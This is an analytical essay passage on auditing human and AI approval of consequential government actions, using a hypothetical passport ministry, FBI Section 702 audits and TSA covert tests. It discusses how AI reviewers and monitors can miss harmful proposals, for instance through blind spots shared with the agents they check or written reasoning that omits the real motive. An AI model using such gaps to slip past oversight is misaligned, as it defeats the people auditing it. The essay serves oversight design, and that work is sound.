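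An auditor who starts with the approval records will find only the actions that went through approval. Some of the FBI's searches for Americans' messages under Section 702 would be missed this way. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI agents were using a filter tool to pick out people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI didn't treat these as searches, so it didn't count them, and agents probably didn't get an attorney's approval or record their reasons. The Justice Department didn't audit them either, and the tool stayed in use until early 2025. The official totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore too low by an unknown amount. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) cites press reports that a classified court opinion found the FBI had kept using a second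 tool of the same kind.

The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) takes a more favorable view, finding that compliance has been high since the 2024 reforms and that advance approval has helped. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) supports this with figures for batches. It reports tens of thousands of improper searches from batches between 2019 and 2021, but only two after September 2023, when every batch began to require an attorney's approval. Both views can be right if the high compliance rate covers only searches the FBI logged.

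Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Justice Department lawyers checked 10,667 searches that the FBI had labeled as not about Americans. They found that 64 were about Americans, and that the FBI had run 57 of those without the required approval.

The ministry's auditor should match each change in the passport database's own records to an approval. The auditor should also read a random sample of the actions classed as routine to see how many are consequential.

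### What to measure

| Measure | Record it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per signature: how many actions one decision to sign covered | A link from each action to its approval | An average hides one very broad approval among thousands of narrow ones |
| Seconds per item: time from opening a request to signing it, divided by the number of items | Both times, and which files the approver opened | Someone may leave a form open over lunch, and a fast decision may be right if a computer has checked the facts |
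| Refusal rate: share of items that approvers refuse | Every proposal, including withdrawn and reworded ones | A low rate may mean good proposals, and a high one careless agents |
| Removal rate: share of batch items that an approver takes out | Each removal and the later decision | A low rate may mean that someone sorted the batches well |
| Share of consequential actions done under standing authority | A label for each action, which the auditor checks on a sample | Officials can lower the share by calling actions routine |
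| Age of each authorization: time since the approvers last signed it | Every version, with dates | A renewal resets the age even if nobody read the text |
| Share of renewals without change | The old and new wording | Good wording may need no change, and the one changed clause may be the dangerous one |
| Catch rate on seeded tests | A sealed list of tests, and each approver's verdict | Tests may be too easy, too few or known in advance |

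Institutions often fail to keep the records needed to calculate a refusal rate. The FBI's deputy director has to approve searches about politicians and journalists. The deputy director who left in January 2025 told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had declined several, while another witness remembered "two or three". Nobody could check, because the FBI recorded only the requests he approved. He had also sent some requests back to be narrowed, which is useful work that a refusal rate doesn't include.

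A low refusal rate is easier to interpret alongside an independent measure of errors, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of proposals and finds that 2% should not go ahead. If the approvers refuse only 0.1% of proposals, they are catching at most one bad proposal in 20. If the auditor finds almost nothing wrong, a 0.1% refusal rate may be fine. Review times also need a baseline, which the auditor can get by timing a few competent people as they do the same reviews without hurrying.

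### Running seeded tests safely

A seeded test is a harmless imitation of a harmful request. Anthropic's planted-command experiment was safe because it changed only the text on the screen, and the ministry can run a similarly safe test through its gate. The auditor submits a proposal to cancel an invented journalist's passport, with an invented file. The gate shows the proposal to the approvers like any other request. If they sign, the gate stores their signatures but sends nothing to the passport system.

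Before each round of tests, the auditor should leave a sealed list of them with a court. Otherwise an official caught proposing to cancel a real journalist's passport could claim that it was only a test. The approvers should know that tests happen, but not when. The auditor should tell them that a request was a test as soon as they have all decided on it, because an approver who thinks it is real may be about to call the police or a newspaper.

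A fair test also gives approvers the evidence they need to catch the error. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that check recommendations, each planted error breaks exactly one stated requirement and the evidence is always visible, so a miss can't be due to missing information. The ministry's auditor could add one fact to the file that contradicts the reason for the cancellation. The auditor could also submit a matching harmless request, without the contradiction, to see whether the approvers simply refuse every request of that kind.

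Airport security shows how such tests can go wrong. The US Transportation Security Administration sends undercover staff through checkpoints with guns and fake bombs. *Aviation Security* (2019), a Government Accountability Office report, compares tests run by local airport staff with tests run by a headquarters team. Checkpoint screeners caught more of the local tests, probably because they often knew they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during testing. At another, a screener said staff recognized the test bag because it was always the same one.

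A separate TSA office ran better tests. Its testers warned the airport's security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and then left. The office chose airports at random and decided beforehand which results it would exclude, so nobody could drop embarrassing results later. According to *Covert Testing*, a TSA web page, testers switch to harder tests once officers learn to spot the old ones. The ministry should likewise leave its tests to an outside auditor, who regularly writes new ones without help from the minister's staff.

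Even then, the tests may be easier to catch than real harmful proposals. Ghanem proposes checking AI systems that review software by dividing their miss rate on flaws that another AI system produced by their miss rate on independently planted ones. Suppose the ministry's AI reviewer misses 10% of the auditor's tests but 30% of the harmful proposals that agents made. The ratio is three, so the tests greatly overstate how well the reviewer catches harmful proposals. One likely cause is that the agents and the reviewer use related models with the same blind spots.

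### How many tests are enough

If the approvers catch three tests out of 20, the measured catch rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. More tests narrow the range:

| Tests | Likely range if approvers catch 15% | Likely range if they catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% to 36% | 30% to 70% |
| 60 | 8% to 26% | 38% to 62% |
| 200 | 11% to 21% | 43% to 57% |

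These are 95% intervals, calculated by the Wilson method, which works fairly well for small samples. A simpler calculation works if the approvers catch none of the 60 tests. With a true catch rate of 5%, the chance of missing all 60 would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or less than 5%, so the true rate is probably below about 5%.

Sixty tests a quarter is roughly one each working day. With about 100 consequential proposals a day, that is rare enough that the approvers shouldn't come to expect them. Sixty tests are enough to detect a very bad catch rate but not a small change, since a fall from 55% to 45% between two quarters could easily be chance. If three approvers see each test, the auditor should count 60 tests rather than 180 verdicts, because the approvers' mistakes overlap.

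### Choosing which real actions to read

The auditor has to read real actions too. As with batches, a random sample would miss most individual errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) defines the escape rate as the expected number of unaudited errors divided by the expected number of all errors. An auditor who chooses actions at random has to read 90% of them to reach an escape rate of 10%.

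A good indicator of doubtful actions, such as the AI system's stated confidence, can reduce the number of actions auditors need to read. If the least confident tenth of actions contains 80% of the errors, reading just that tenth lets 20% of the errors escape. The paper is about how to audit as little as possible while keeping the escape rate below a chosen limit, even if the errors change in response to earlier audits.

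An agent's confidence is a poor guide to abuse, because the agent may be sure that it correctly carried out an order to block a critic's passport. The ministry's auditor could look instead for names that an official added by hand, or for people targeted by several different actions. The auditor would still need a random sample to measure the overall rate of abuse.

### Two quarters at the ministry

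Suppose an auditor compares two quarters of 60 working days each:

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions proposed | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Decided individually | 5,460 (91%) | 2,400 (40%) |
| Decided in batches | 300 (5%) | 300 (5%) |
| Done under standing authority | 240 (4%) | 3,300 (55%) |
| Most consequential actions under one signature | 240 | 3,300 |
| Time per individual decision | 2.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
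| Refusal rate, individual decisions | 4% | 4% |
| Removal rate, batches | 1% | 1% |
| Age of the oldest authorization | 90 days | 90 days |
| Authorizations renewed without change | 38 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Seeded tests caught, individual decisions | 33 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Actions carried out without valid signatures | 0 | 0 |

The approvers now decide individually on far fewer consequential actions than in the first quarter. They spend longer on each decision and catch slightly more of the tests, although that gain could be chance. If harmful requests were spread evenly across all consequential actions, individual review would have caught about 50% of them in the first quarter (91% × 55%) and 24% in the second (40% × 60%). A minister who wanted to abuse the system would send them all by a route that avoids individual review, which would then catch none of them.

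The auditor traces the 3,300 actions to a single authorization for blocking the passports of people under a court travel ban in a smuggling case. At its last renewal, the ministry's staff added the words "or police notice", raised the limit from 250 blocks to 4,000, and raised the other limits to match. They put the new text in a batch with 37 unchanged renewals, and the approvers signed all 38 in six minutes, less than ten seconds each. The approvers still received the names every week, but nobody suspended the authorization when the list grew from about 20 names to 275.

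Next, the auditor submits 60 false police notices about invented people with no connection to smuggling. The gate accepts every one, so the catch rate on this route is probably below 5%. The auditor also reads 200 of the 3,300 real cases and finds 14 whose files contain no link to smuggling. One of the 14 is a lawyer, and two had organized a protest. A rate of 14 in 200 suggests about 230 such cases among the 3,300, with a likely range of 140 to 380.

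The finding could read:

> Every action had valid signatures. Approvers decided individually on 40% of consequential actions in the second quarter, down from 91% in the first. The whole drop resulted from one amendment that they signed as part of a batch.

Moving toward standing authority isn't always a fault. Ghanem argues that checking a sample of actions done under a narrow permission catches more than rushed approval of many actions. On this view, an institution may widen such permissions as long as it records who decided to do so. If the approvers had considered the amendment separately before signing it, the auditor might criticize their judgment but couldn't say that they had lost control. The amendment needed its own approval under the ministry's rules because it changed which cases the approvers would see in future.

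The auditor recommends these repairs, in order:

1. Copy the logs before telling anyone in the ministry about the finding.
2. Suspend the amended text, which any one approver can do. Police-notice cases then go to the quorum individually. They add about 51 decisions a day, for a total of 91, and the approvers have time for 120.
3. Lift every current block that rests only on a police notice, and tell the people affected. About 500 such blocks are still running. The approvers could review only 29 of them a day, so most would expire before anyone looked at them. Some smugglers may leave the country, but the police can ask for an emergency block on the most urgent cases.
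4. Change the gate so that it rejects any batch containing an amended authorization.
5. Find out who wrote the amendment and who put it in the batch.
6. Repeat the 60 tests on this route next quarter.

The repairs don't include retraining the approvers, because their individual decisions haven't become worse. Each repair needs a named person and a deadline. Starting in 2015, TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses they had found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them, and GAO found that it sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

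### Who should do the audit

Internal auditors know an institution's systems, but the institution's head controls their careers. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's audit office, created in 2020, has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025, its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and lose its most senior post.

The Justice Department lawyers who also audit FBI searches work outside the bureau, but they have no independent access to its search systems and start from logs the FBI gives them every week. The inspector general's review relied on the lawyers' judgments instead of examining individual searches. Both outside checks could therefore miss anything the FBI left out of its logs. The 2024 law required the department to audit every search about an American, but that requirement was to end no later than April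 20, 2026.

The ministry's auditor should be able to read the gate's logs and the databases directly, and to question approvers and officials under oath. The auditor also needs a fixed term and a budget that the minister can't cut.

Someone independent has to appoint the auditor, which is difficult to arrange even for a legislature. GAO works for Congress, but the president nominates its head after a bipartisan congressional commission recommends candidates (Foundation for American Innovation, *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century*, 2026). The last head's term ended in December 2025, and Brown was still acting head when addressing the Senate the following April (*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

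A court is harder for a minister to influence, but it usually hears only cases that people bring, and someone who doesn't know why their passport stopped working may never bring one. A legislative committee can call witnesses, but the minister's party may control it. It seems safest for the auditor to report to a court and to committee members from both the government and the opposition at the same time.

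Several auditors cost more than one, and their work can overlap. The inspector general found that the FBI's audit office and the Justice Department were both reviewing every search about an American, and wanted less duplication. But the report also recommended that the department keep reviewing all of these searches, partly because the FBI's office was short of staff.

Audits can also make staff too cautious. Some FBI employees spoke of "FISA jail", and witnesses thought "audit fatigue" was discouraging colleagues from running useful searches. Yet between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it decided. The ministry should clear typing errors quickly and reserve its investigations for people who avoid approval.

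### Logging and flagging government AI

Forethought's 2026 proposals would make it easier for outsiders to audit the US government's use of AI. Agencies would have to log their use of AI comprehensively, and the logs would be federal records, which officials can't lawfully delete at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to a congressional committee or a court like the FISA court. GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security, and whistleblowers in that field would have more freedom to talk to Congress.

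Justice Department lawyers told the court that they had no historical data to show whether searches with the FBI's filter tool followed the rules, a gap that better logs would have helped fill. Forethought expects AI systems to be easier to audit than officials, since they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check. But the written reasoning may leave out what drove a decision, so the log should above all contain the action, the approval behind it, and exactly what the approvers saw.

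Automatic flagging could overwhelm a committee, since even an accurate AI reviewer would raise about 40 false alarms a day at the ministry alone. It might be more useful to flag changes in a pattern, such as a jump in the share of consequential actions done under standing authority. The oversight body should write the flagging rules itself, because otherwise the ministry decides what the body sees.

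Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle to auditing. The most sensitive uses are often classified, and legislatures often lack access and technical staff. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so a company can't replace a log that an agency failed to keep. A complete log is also dangerous because it shows whom the government has been looking at, so reading it should require permission and leave a record too.

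Staffing is a smaller obstacle for one ministry than for a whole government. If each seeded test takes two hours to prepare and each sampled file takes half an hour to read, 60 tests and 200 files a quarter would take 220 hours, or less than half of one person's time. Repeating this across hundreds of agencies would take many more people, some with security clearances. GAO (2026) plans to expand its own use of AI but warns of inaccurate results and data breaches.

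Forethought sees an opportunity to require logging through the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year, especially when the party opposing the president controls Congress and wants more oversight. That party may no longer want more oversight once it wins the presidency, so the logging requirement should be in a permanent law before then.
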